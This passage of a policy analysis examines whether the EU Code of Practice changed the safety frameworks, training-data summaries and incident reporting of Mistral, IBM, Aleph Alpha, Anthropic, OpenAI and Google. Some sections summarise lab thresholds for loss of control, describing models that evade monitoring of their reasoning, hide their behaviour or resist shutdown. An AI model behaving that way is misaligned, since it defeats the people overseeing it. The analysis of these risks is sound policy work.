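| Mistral should have a Framework and does not | Its missed Seoul promise, and the chance that Medium 3.5 or Large 4 is above the threshold | Compute figures above the threshold and confirmation from the AI Office that it received no Framework |

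The second explanation fits best until October 2026. Mistral had publicly labelled its main recent models as ordinary, and filing a Framework for models it said were outside the category would have been odd. It could have written one early or voluntarily, but nothing public suggests it did.

Large 4 makes the first explanation more plausible than before, but Mistral would need a good reason for not publishing a summary. The people who run a downloadable model do much of the work of reducing its risks, and they need to know what the developer found. Mistral could also avoid publishing if Large 4 were "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. That would be hard to argue if the reference model predated the Code, because Mistral heavily advertises Large 4's progress in coding and cybersecurity.

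The third explanation is the most serious but has the weakest evidence. Mistral failed to keep a voluntary promise for almost two years, which shows that publishing a framework was not a priority, but doesn't show that it would ignore a legal duty. It has published other AI Act documents, such as its summaries of training content. This explanation would become much stronger if Medium 3.5, which Mistral has labelled as ordinary, turned out to be above the threshold and not to share a pre-training run with Medium 3.0.

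Mistral could settle most of this by publishing two things, its classification of Large 4 and the compute behind it.

### Has the Code changed Mistral's practice?

Large 3 probably did not make Mistral subject to the safety chapter. Medium 3.5 may have, depending on how Mistral trained it, and Large 4 may have done so from autumn 2026. Large 2 is probably near or above the threshold, but its deadline has not yet passed.

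Mistral had published no safety framework, so its earlier public commitments fell about as far short of the chapter as they could, and further short than Amazon's or Microsoft's. It may still have had internal rules.

Since signing, Mistral has classified its models under the AI Act, written incident reporting and withdrawal into its customer terms, and had outsiders test Large 4 with fewer restrictions before releasing the weights. It still has no framework that the public can readily find. By February 2026, Amazon had expanded its testing and Microsoft had rewritten its framework. Mistral, which has the most to add, has therefore made the least visible progress on its framework, the central document in the Code's safety chapter.

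The Code deserves only limited credit for the changes. In its customer terms, Mistral mentions the AI Act but not the Code, and the Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents. The clause on withdrawing a model whose risk has become "unacceptable" is closer to the Code's wording, so the Code may have influenced it. The testing of Large 4 also had a commercial purpose, because Mistral was trying to sell the model to the kind of organisations that tested it.

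On the public evidence, Mistral counts against the claim. It had a wide gap to close but did not change much, most likely because for most of the period it did not think the safety chapter applied to its models.

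## IBM and Aleph Alpha: signatories the safety chapter may not reach

Some of Mistral's recent models are so close to the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 training operations that whether the safety chapter applies depends on how much data they were trained on. IBM and Aleph Alpha, a German company that sells AI to businesses and public authorities, are much further below it. Their best-documented models each took around a twentieth of that amount or less to train. If the Code changed anything at these two companies, it more likely changed how they handle documentation and copyright, which the other two chapters cover.

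Aleph Alpha may not have signed the safety chapter. *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in late July that the company had told the AI Office it would sign only the transparency and copyright chapters. The European Commission's list of signatories marks only xAI as a partial signatory, so Aleph Alpha may have later decided to sign the safety chapter too.

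But the list may not record when a provider leaves out a chapter that wouldn't apply to it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the safety chapter is optional for providers that aren't developing a systemic-risk model and don't intend to. If they sign it, the Commission expects them to name the models they will apply it to. If the list doesn't record such omissions, it doesn't show whether IBM signed the safety chapter either.

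### How far the models are from the threshold

IBM publishes unusually good figures for its Granite language models. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, the company multiplies the 832,102 chip-hours it used to train Granite 3.0 8B by a measured speed of 6.8 × 10^17 operations per chip-hour, which gives 5.66 × 10^23. The usual formula gives almost the same result for 8 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens:

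6 × 8 × 10^9 × 1.2 × 10^13 ≈ 5.8 × 10^23 operations

The other estimates in this table use the same formula:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute | Share of 10^25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM Granite 3.0 8B | 8 billion | 12 trillion | 5.7 × 10^23 | 6% |
| IBM Granite 4.0 Small | 6 billion of 30 billion | 12 trillion | 4.3 × 10^23 | 4% |
| Aleph Alpha Pharia-1 7B | 7.04 billion | 7.7 trillion | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3% |
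| Aleph Alpha Kolibri | 3.46 billion of 78.1 billion | About 24 trillion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5% |

IBM also estimates that the whole Granite 3.0 family took 5.3 × 10^24 operations, including every experiment with data mixtures and settings. That total covers several models but is only about half the threshold for a single model.

IBM has since released Granite 4.1 and 4.2, which these figures don't cover. If IBM trained them on 12 trillion tokens too, a model would have to use about 139 billion parameters per token to reach the threshold. That is more than four times the full size of Granite 4.0 Small, so the newer models are unlikely to have reached it.

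Aleph Alpha released Kolibri on 3 October 2026, and the trade publication LeMagIT covered the launch three days later. *Aleph Alpha Kolibri* (Kumar, 2026) gives the model's size and training data, based on Aleph Alpha's technical report. Kumar is an engineer at IBM and has a friend on the Kolibri team, but these technical figures don't depend on his opinion of the model.

Kolibri would be easy to misclassify. Each of its 50 layers contains 384 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only six of them, plus one that processes every token. Putting all 78.1 billion parameters into the formula gives 1.1 × 10^25, just above the threshold. Counting only the parameters the model uses for each token gives about a twentieth of the threshold.

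The hardware supports the lower figure. Aleph Alpha pre-trained Kolibri on 768 Nvidia B200 chips, according to Le Fil IA's *Aleph Alpha lance Kolibri, un modèle MoE anglais-allemand en poids ouverts* (2026). If those chips worked as efficiently as the similar ones Microsoft used for its 2026 base model, they would have needed about a year to reach 10^25 operations.

Aleph Alpha also used other companies' models to rephrase web text for the training data, and the compute used for this can count towards the total. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. Even if Mistral-NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model that Aleph Alpha used for German text, had generated all 24 trillion tokens, that would have added only about 6 × 10^23 operations.

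The Commission is also unlikely to designate Kolibri on the basis of its capabilities. LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026) notes that the model isn't the best-performing open reasoning model and that its advantages are proficiency in German, compliance with European law and efficiency.

Aleph Alpha also adapts other companies' models for its customers. It would normally become the provider of a systemic-risk model it modified only if the changes took at least 3.3 × 10^24 operations, more than six times the number it used for Kolibri.

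### IBM governs how businesses use AI

After promising a safety framework at Seoul, IBM published a summary of the AI governance it already had, which began well before anyone wrote frontier safety frameworks. IBM (2024) dates its Principles for Trust and Transparency to 2018 and describes an AI Ethics Board with its own processes, guidelines and education programmes. IBM also joined the EU's AI Pact, a set of voluntary pledges, and promised to review its high-risk AI systems and teach its staff about AI.

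The AI Act classifies a system as "high-risk" mainly because of its use, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, and the term means something quite different from "systemic risk". An ethics board can ask whether a high-risk system is fair, whether people can understand its decisions and whether the customer should be using AI for that purpose at all.

A frontier safety framework starts from what the model can do, whoever uses it. A language model might be acceptable for a bank's customer service and still be able to help an attacker write malware. A review of the bank's project wouldn't reveal that, because the bank has no interest in malware. IBM would have to test the model itself for dangerous abilities.

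Some of IBM's more recent measures are closer to the safety chapter. Schellman, an audit firm, examined Granite's training data while auditing for ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. IBM gave two outside firms early access to Granite to look for ways to make it misbehave. It also planned to pay vetted hackers to find flaws, starting in summer 2025, so it probably made that plan before signing the Code.

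IBM has a sizeable safety team as well. It told Stanford CRFM that 26% of the staff developing Granite work under a model safety director. But the director reports to the vice-president in charge of the models, and under the Code, oversight should preferably be independent of development.

These measures add outside scrutiny but set no limit on what a Granite model may be able to do. That is reasonable for models this small, since an attacker can download much stronger ones for free, but it leaves IBM's Seoul promise unfulfilled.

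Signing made commercial sense for IBM. The Commission checks signatories mainly on whether they follow the Code, while companies outside it may face more requests for information and model access. IBM's customers are businesses, which need to know that the models they build on are legal. Signing also carried little risk, because a signatory can withdraw at any time.

### Why Aleph Alpha signed

Aleph Alpha once wanted to compete with the leading labs. In September 2024 it moved from training foundation models to selling PhariaAI, a system that companies and public bodies can run on their own servers or a German cloud, according to Europe Alternatives' *Aleph Alpha*. Bertuzzi linked this change of business to the decision to leave out the safety chapter. Aleph Alpha partly returned to building models with Kolibri, which it trained from scratch, but Kolibri is much cheaper to train and run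 than a frontier model.

In April 2026 Aleph Alpha and Cohere, a Canadian developer that has also signed the Code, announced a plan to merge. The companies of Schwarz Group, a German retail conglomerate, committed €500 million in financing, according to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026). Europe Alternatives lists the merger as pending regulatory approval. If it goes ahead, whether the safety chapter applies to the combined company will depend on its models. Cohere would bring a safety framework, though one without capability thresholds.

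Aleph Alpha's *A Signature and a Stance* gives three reasons for supporting the Code: transparency towards customers and authorities, lighter duties for small providers, and enforcement through dialogue. The company had contributed to the drafting and believed the final text "affirms our direction". The post doesn't mention systemic risk. If Aleph Alpha signed because the Code matched what it already did, it wasn't promising to change much.

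The main safety evidence for Aleph Alpha's earlier model is in its model card, *Pharia-1-LLM-7B-control*. Aleph Alpha gave its own models and two competitors prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The version of Pharia with extra safety training gave unsafe answers 8.9% of the time, and the version without it did so 35% of the time. The rate was 3.0% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 5.1% for Mistral 7B.

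Aleph Alpha deserves credit for publishing results in which its models did worse than competitors' models. But like Microsoft's and Mistral's refusal tests, these results don't measure how much the models could help someone cause a disaster. In its model card, Aleph Alpha also bans uses such as terrorism and writing malicious code, but the card doesn't set out capability tests or conditions for withholding a model.

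### What signing required instead

The transparency chapter provides a standard form that signatories fill in to document a model for the AI Office and for businesses that build on the model. The form covers the model's design, training process, training data, and compute and energy use.

Even this chapter may hardly affect IBM or Aleph Alpha, because of the AI Act's exemption for open-source models. Granite and Kolibri probably qualify, since both have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Pharia probably doesn't, because its licence allows only research and educational use.

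The copyright chapter has no such exemption. A signatory must draw up a copyright policy, keep it up to date and follow it, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. When it collects web data, it must respect machine-readable opt-out signals from rightsholders, such as a website's robots.txt file. It must also take steps to prevent outputs that infringe copyright, and give rightsholders a way to complain. The chapter only encourages companies to publish a summary of the policy, so a signatory could change its practice considerably without outsiders noticing.

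The AI Act itself requires providers to publish a summary of training content, and Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* confirms that this duty covers open-source providers too. Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) points out that the Commission's template for the summary is mandatory, unlike the Code. IBM and Aleph Alpha would therefore have to publish a summary for each new model even if they had never signed the Code.

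### What the two companies published

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin collects and grades these summaries. Its method, described in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), uses 242 measures. "Transparency" covers how clear, complete, consistent and correct a summary is, and "usefulness" covers whether people such as copyright holders can find, understand and act on it.

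AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* has graded 64 summaries, and Kolibri's is one of only two to get an A+ for transparency. No model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google gets more than a C+. Kolibri's grade for usefulness is lower, at C+.

Aleph Alpha's public documentation has clearly improved. The European Open Source AI Index describes the company's first model family, Luminous, as "certainly not a transparent" one and places the later Pharia around the middle of its ranking. For Kolibri, Aleph Alpha published a 189-page technical report as well as the training summary. However, the improvement began with Pharia, before the Code existed.

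IBM, by contrast, had been open about its data for years. Red Hat's *IBM's Granite foundation model*, from an IBM subsidiary, cites a 2024 industry review that praised Granite's data disclosures. In Stanford CRFM's index, IBM got full marks on the same 26 data, compute and energy indicators on which Mistral got zero. IBM named its largest public datasets, its four data suppliers and its web crawler, and said it checks robots.txt for every address.

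Yet the AI Accountability Lab couldn't find the mandatory summary for Granite 4.0 H, 4.1, 4.1 Vision or 4.2, and it lists no summary for any other IBM model. IBM may have published one somewhere obscure, but Blankvoort and colleagues note that a provider must make the summary available alongside the model, so that would still be a problem. IBM has already disclosed much of the content elsewhere, which suggests that it paid too little attention to the legal format more than that it wanted secrecy.

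Results for other small signatories are just as mixed. Pleias, Bria AI and Domyn have some of the best summaries, while the lab found no summaries for three models from Almawave, two from WRITER and one from ServiceNow. Developers that never signed, such as the Swiss AI Initiative and Hugging Face, also got high grades, so signing doesn't predict a good summary. Developers that train mostly on public data probably find the template easier to fill in and have less reason to be vague.

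All 46 models that the lab lists as missing summaries come from companies that signed the Code. This may only mean that the lab checked signatories more carefully, not that they complied less. For example, Alibaba, a major developer that hasn't signed, appears among neither the published summaries nor the missing ones.

The timing also suggests that signing had little effect. By 12 January 2026, more than five months after most companies signed, Blankvoort and colleagues had found only five summaries from any provider. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports 39 by early August, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. The lab has since found 80. New models released over that period explain some of the increase, but companies seem to have responded more to the prospect of enforcement than to their signatures.

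It is harder to tell whether the copyright chapter changed anything. IBM's crawler rules and its removal of suspected pirated data fit the chapter well, but the company was already promoting Granite's careful use of data in 2024. Aleph Alpha said at Pharia's launch that the model's training complied fully with EU copyright law. The Code may have led both companies to write down and maintain what they were already doing, which would be useful to a regulator but hard for outsiders to see.

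### Does signing early still help?

A company could sign now to prepare for a larger model later. It could voluntarily apply the safety chapter to a small model and learn where its procedures fail while the stakes are low. Nothing public suggests that IBM or Aleph Alpha has done this.

Neither company seems to be approaching the threshold of 10^25 operations on its own. Aleph Alpha's Kolibri took only about 1.5 times as much compute as its Pharia, which came out two years earlier. At that rate, the company would need around 15 years to reach the threshold, but two models are too few for a forecast, and the merger with Cohere could quickly change that rate. IBM's Granite 4.0 Small took slightly less compute than its earlier Granite 3.0 8B.

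Signing may also reassure customers, and Aleph Alpha clearly hopes it will. The company later signed a second EU code, on labelling AI-generated content. In *Transparency as One Pillar of Sovereign AI*, Körner calls trust European AI's "strongest selling point", and Kumar mentions the company's signature when explaining why a ministry or car supplier might choose Kolibri.

For these buyers, the signature is weak evidence of reliability. A company can sign with little effort if the most demanding chapter doesn't apply to it, and IBM's missing summaries show that a signatory can still neglect a basic legal duty. A buyer would learn more from Kolibri's training summary or IBM's outside audit. The list of signatories could also mislead buyers, because it places IBM and Aleph Alpha beside Anthropic without indicating how different their duties are.

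### Did the Code change either company?

| | IBM | Aleph Alpha |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the safety chapter bind it? | Very probably not, unless a newer Granite model is far larger than its predecessors | No, on any plausible compute estimate, and it may not have signed the chapter |
| How far short was its earlier practice? | Far short on severe risks, but already strong on data disclosure | Far short on severe risks, and average on documentation |
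| What visibly changed? | More outside scrutiny of Granite, but no severe-risk framework and no training summary that specialists could find | Much better documentation for Kolibri, including an excellent training summary, but no severe-risk framework |
| Does the Code deserve credit? | Little, since IBM's openness about data came first and it was probably planning the extra scrutiny before it signed | Perhaps some for the documentation, though the law required the summary and the improvement began earlier |

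## Anthropic, OpenAI and Google: what changed where frameworks already existed

IBM and Aleph Alpha signed the Code, but their models were far too small for its safety chapter to apply. The chapter clearly covers models from the three leading labs, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which already had mature safety frameworks. If the Code mattered mainly for companies with thin frameworks, it should have changed little at these three labs.

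Two days after the Code came out, Henry Papadatos, who had given feedback on the drafts, predicted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that the Code would "likely shift frontier AI companies' practices toward safer ones". He pointed out that no company's framework fully covered all four of the Code's mandatory risks, and that companies tended to test what a model could do without estimating how likely it was to cause harm or how bad the harm would be.

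The labs stressed continuity instead. When it announced that it would sign, Anthropic described transparency, safety and accountability as values it had long championed. This claim had some basis. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* collects, from the public documents of more than a dozen companies, passages relevant to the safety measures in the Code's third draft. A relevant passage can still fall well short of what a measure requires, but the drafters were clearly building on what developers already did or had promised to do.

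### The frameworks in July 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, tied thresholds for dangerous capabilities to packages of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, Anthropic had to apply its level 3 safeguards. These were meant to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and to stop non-state attackers from stealing the model's parameters. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

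Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for weapons and two for automated AI research. It had none for cyberattacks, which Anthropic was still assessing, and it left out persuasion because Anthropic thought the capability was not yet well enough understood.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, set two levels of dangerous capability for biological and chemical weapons, for cyberattacks and for AI that improves itself. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

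Google DeepMind was using the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in February 2025. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) summarises it as covering misuse and "deceptive alignment", where a model only appears to share its developers' goals. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

All three labs therefore had the basic procedures that the Code requires and had used them on released models. None of their frameworks covered harmful manipulation.

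### Anthropic and OpenAI wrote second documents

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect in California, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control, and it sets tiers for judging a model's capabilities. Anthropic said in the announcement that it would use the framework to comply with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", but did not name the EU. It said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain as a voluntary statement of best practice.

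Anthropic says that much of the compliance framework describes practices it had followed for years. The coverage of manipulation may be newer. Anthropic did not mention this risk when it described the framework in December, but it did in the description on its transparency page of July 2026. Anthropic either added the risk in between or left it out of the first description. As with Microsoft, the Code is a more likely reason for including manipulation than SB 53.

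OpenAI was more explicit. On 28 May 2026 it announced a Frontier Governance Framework that applies relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework to "specific regulatory obligations". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes itself as both the company's safety framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the Code. This is unusually direct evidence that a signatory has written the Framework the safety chapter requires, and Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral have published nothing as clear.

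The document sets three tiers for cyber offence. A model reaches the second tier if, for instance, it can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the third if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The document also sets three tiers for weapons, though OpenAI mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical ones and argues that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons outside classified settings.

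The tiers for loss of control depend on how independently a model can work and how well it can deceive. At the second tier, a model can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring, including monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

Parts of the text follow the Code closely. OpenAI lists four groups of security measures whose titles almost exactly match four headings in the Code's security appendix, including the awkward "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters". OpenAI also says it estimates both the probability and the severity of harm from weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, the practice Papadatos had found missing.

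In other places OpenAI promises less than the Code requires. It says it "may" ask independent evaluators for help, whereas the Code requires outside testing, with limited exceptions. The summary also contains no forecast of when OpenAI's models might reach the next tier. OpenAI may address both in the full text it gives the AI Office.

The older Preparedness Framework did not change. METR still listed Version 2 in December 2025, and OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes the framework as "in place since 2023 and updated in 2025". OpenAI published that statement on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. It explains how OpenAI's practices align with the Code, but OpenAI had followed most of the safety practices it lists "for years", such as testing models before release and publishing system cards (reports on a model's tests and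 safeguards). The Frontier Governance Framework is the main item OpenAI presents as a response to the Code's safety rules.

### Google revised its existing framework

Google has not written a separate compliance document. On 22 September 2025, it published version 3.0 of its framework, which added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to models that might resist human control or shutdown (SiliconANGLE, *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation*, 2025).

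Google DeepMind's framework was due for a new version in the autumn of 2025 with or without the Code. The company lists earlier versions from May 2024 and February 2025, so it was already revising the document every seven to nine months. The new version's date is therefore only weak evidence that the Code prompted it, even though the first Frameworks under the Code were due around the middle of that month.

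Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026) does not mention the Code, but it promises a review at least once a year, and sooner if Google has reason to believe that the framework's adequacy or Google's adherence to it "has been materially undermined". The Code sets the same schedule in almost the same words. Google also uses the phrase about hardening interface-access that appears in OpenAI's document, and the two companies are unlikely to have arrived at it independently.

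In version 3.1 of its framework, Google added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers weapons, and the other covers models that understand their situation and can hide their behaviour well enough that Google cannot rule out their "significantly undermining human control". Once a model reaches the second level, Google will periodically assess the risk of misalignment, including from sensitive uses inside the company, and will monitor the model's written reasoning if necessary to keep the risk acceptable.

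Google also raised its recommended security for models that reach its misuse thresholds. Earlier versions of its framework recommended Security Level 2 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. The new "Security Level 2+" adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, with measures such as dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response.

A researcher at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, welcomed both changes in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* but criticised its new governance section. Google says there that it has clearly assigned responsibility for managing risks, but doesn't say who decides what, who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The Code asks for clear responsibility, so this is a gap in the public text, though Google may give the AI Office more detail.

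The three labs' documents now cover the Code's mandatory risks like this:

| Document | Weapons | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's voluntary policy, May 2025 | Two thresholds | Under assessment, no threshold | Partly, through automated AI research | Left out |
| Anthropic's voluntary policy, July 2026 | Two thresholds, for chemical and biological weapons only | No threshold | A threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Left out |
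| Anthropic's compliance framework, as described in July 2026 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Two levels | Two levels | Partly, through AI that improves itself | Left out |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Three tiers | Three tiers | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Listed, no tiers |
| Google's framework, February 2025 | Covered | Covered | Covered as deceptive alignment | Left out |
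| Google's framework, April 2026 | Two thresholds | One threshold | One lower threshold, plus two for automated AI research | One exploratory threshold |

Companies responded differently to the Code's requirement on manipulation. Google set a threshold, which it calls exploratory, for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, resulting in severe harm. OpenAI lists the risk but argues that monitoring after release often addresses it better than testing beforehand, which is much the same position it took in April 2025, when it dropped its persuasion tests. OpenAI therefore added the heading the Code requires but hardly changed its practice, as Microsoft did when it listed manipulation without setting risk levels. The Code requires measurable tiers for this risk, and judging by the published text, neither company has them.

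### New duties towards a regulator

Before the Code, the labs had no real equivalent of the duty to report to the AI Office. They already published system cards, but each lab decided what to put in them. The Code prescribes what a Model Report must contain, and the AI Office can ask for more.

OpenAI describes the most detailed procedure for updating a Model Report. It will update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for instance after further training, a serious incident or a new integration that makes the model more dangerous. For its most capable models, it will also decide every six months whether an update is necessary. It takes the exceptions from the Code and cites the relevant appendix.

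Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months under its voluntary policy. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the information in them seems broadly consistent with what the Code's reports require. Anthropic can probably use much of the same work for both. But the Risk Reports go further in two respects that can't be attributed to the Code. They are public, apart from redactions, and they cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

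Incident reporting changed most visibly at Google. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. Version 3.1 of Google's framework refers to monitoring models after release and to "detection, mitigation, response and/or reporting" of incidents in its risk areas. This is a thin commitment, because "and/or" leaves open whether Google will report a given incident. But the Code's reporting deadlines bind Google regardless of the framework's wording.

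Under OpenAI's internal plan for safety incidents, staff assess whether each one must be reported and, if so, inform the authorities within the legal deadline. Anthropic's compliance framework also covers its response to incidents.

OpenAI has changed who is formally responsible too. It names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of its systemic-risk models in the EU and has that company's board oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes". This meets the Code's wording, which suggests oversight by a board committee or a similar body. It is less clear how much influence the directors of an Irish subsidiary have over a training run that the parent company plans in California. Material changes to the framework also go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which may matter more than the Irish board's oversight.

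Finally, the labs have to check whether they follow their own rules. Under the Code, OpenAI promises to assess this yearly and to plan a remedy for any failure it finds. Google's yearly review also covers whether it follows its rules. Each year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic has followed the main procedures of its voluntary policy.

None of the three had to give the European Commission a report like this before August 2025. Their mature frameworks saved them some work, because they already had evaluations to put in the report, but they still had to submit it.

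### Did any decision change?

Reports and procedures matter mainly if they affect what a lab trains or releases. They may have done so in two cases from 2026, but neither case is clear.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September on safety grounds. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is too high and further safeguards can't reduce it enough. But its Preparedness Framework contained conditions for halting deployment before the Code existed. OpenAI could have cancelled the release under either document, and its stated reason fits both.

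The other case concerns Anthropic's cybersecurity models, which it was not yet offering in the EU in April. *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (Landauro, 2026) reported that the Commission was discussing them with the company anyway. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Code obliges Anthropic to assess and mitigate risks from a service "that may or may not be offered in Europe".

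The Commission reads the Code broadly. Papadatos had understood the AI Act to cover only models on the EU market, and he considered the exclusion of internal models a serious gap. If the Commission's reading holds, the Commission can use the Code to question a lab about a dangerous model before any European customer can use that model.

Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners for defensive security work, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It presents this limited release as part of its safeguards against misuse of cyber capabilities. That would be a good reason to restrict such a model anywhere, so it does not follow that the Code kept the models out of Europe.

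The Code could easily affect a lab's decisions without the public seeing it. Labs make their case for release in a Model Report, which the AI Office keeps confidential. If a lab delays a model by three weeks to finish an evaluation for that report, it has no duty to announce the delay or the reason.

### Anthropic's retreat from its pause promise

As the labs took on these duties, they also weakened some of their voluntary promises. In the clearest case, Anthropic's 2025 policy was "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Anthropic removed that language on 24 February 2026.

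In its place, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it has kept this structure in later revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic will maintain its level 3 protections against chemical and biological misuse, but protection against theft by states, which the old policy required at higher capability levels, is now only a recommendation.

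Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated AI research. Under the 2025 policy, a model that could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic triggered tighter security and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Under the July 2026 policy, the threshold is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research. A separate threshold for misaligned systems applies earlier, but it mainly commits Anthropic to describing the risk and its monitoring in its Risk Reports.

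Anthropic argues that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Another of Anthropic's reasons, according to Williams and Freund, is that the company has an incentive to conclude that its model hasn't crossed a threshold if crossing it could force an expensive pause.

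Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the revision broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund were also negative at first, because they think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to a more favourable view, in particular because the new Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals make Anthropic more transparent, though both still rely largely on self-reporting. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. The old promise, they add, was weaker than it sounded, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent ones.

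The point about the footnote is fair, but the loss remains. The old policy required Anthropic to invoke an exception to proceed, which people would have noticed, whereas the new one lets it publish a report that the risk is high and explain why it is going ahead.

Google makes a similar allowance for competitors. When judging whether a model's misuse risk is acceptable, it may consider whether other companies' models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. It also regards its recommended security levels as useful only if the whole field adopts them. This reasoning can be correct for each release but dangerous overall, because every lab can cite its least careful rival.

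### The Code as a floor

Comparing how much the frameworks improved misses any decline the Code prevented. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would otherwise have weakened their frameworks further, the Code could have had a large effect without making any of those frameworks better than they were in July 2025. Papadatos partly had this possibility in mind when he called the Code "a regulatory floor", although he meant a minimum for later policies to build on.

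Anthropic made a related argument about California's law. It wrote in December 2025 that SB 53 would ensure that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as competition intensified. Two months later it openly gave up its most famous promise, the pause promise. A legal minimum protects only what the law requires, and this promise was in a separate policy that Anthropic had just classified as voluntary.

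The best evidence for a floor is that when Anthropic revised its voluntary policy in February, it removed radiological and nuclear risks and the references to cyber operations, but kept all of them in its compliance framework. Without a legal reason to have the compliance framework, Anthropic might have had no published framework for assessing these risks at a time when its models were becoming much better at cyberattacks.

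But the compliance framework came first, so Anthropic may have felt free to narrow its voluntary policy because the framework already covered the rest. In that case, the law didn't prevent anything, and Anthropic only moved text from one document to the other.

Changes to security commitments are a second piece of evidence, and are roughly what we would see if the Code set a floor. According to Papadatos, a company's security goal under the Code should cover non-state attackers, insiders and any other attackers the company should expect. Anthropic kept its protection against non-state attackers but stopped promising protection against states. Google, which started lower, raised its standard to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Both ended near the Code's explicit minimum. However, two cases can't establish a pattern, and a company with a sufficiently dangerous model should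 arguably expect states among its attackers.

The Code's minimum requirements are least certain for decisions to proceed with a dangerous model, which is where they matter most. Signatories must base decisions about developing, releasing and using a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) presents this rule alongside the labs' own frameworks. Under the rule, Anthropic must still hold back a model with unacceptable risks, even though it no longer voluntarily promises to do so.

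However, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. If a lab counts its competitors' weak safeguards in favour of release, as Google does for misuse, the minimum standard can fall as safeguards across the industry get worse. The Code limits this somewhat by requiring state-of-the-art criteria. Its exemption for "similarly safe" models also allows comparison only with a model whose risks the company has no reason to think unacceptable. But that exemption concerns testing and publication, and the AI Office would have to decide whether a looser comparison is enough to justify a release.

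The Code also can't stop a company from reducing stronger commitments to the minimum it sets. Anthropic's promise of security against states went beyond the Code's explicit minimum, and the Code did nothing to preserve it. Leading labs that keep their voluntary promises separate from their legal duties may find the promises easier to cut, because they can point out that they still comply with the law.

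### How much did the Code change at the leading labs?

The safety chapter binds all three labs more clearly than any other signatory. OpenAI explicitly says that it provides systemic-risk models in the EU. The later deadline for older models makes little difference, because the labs have since trained and released newer ones.

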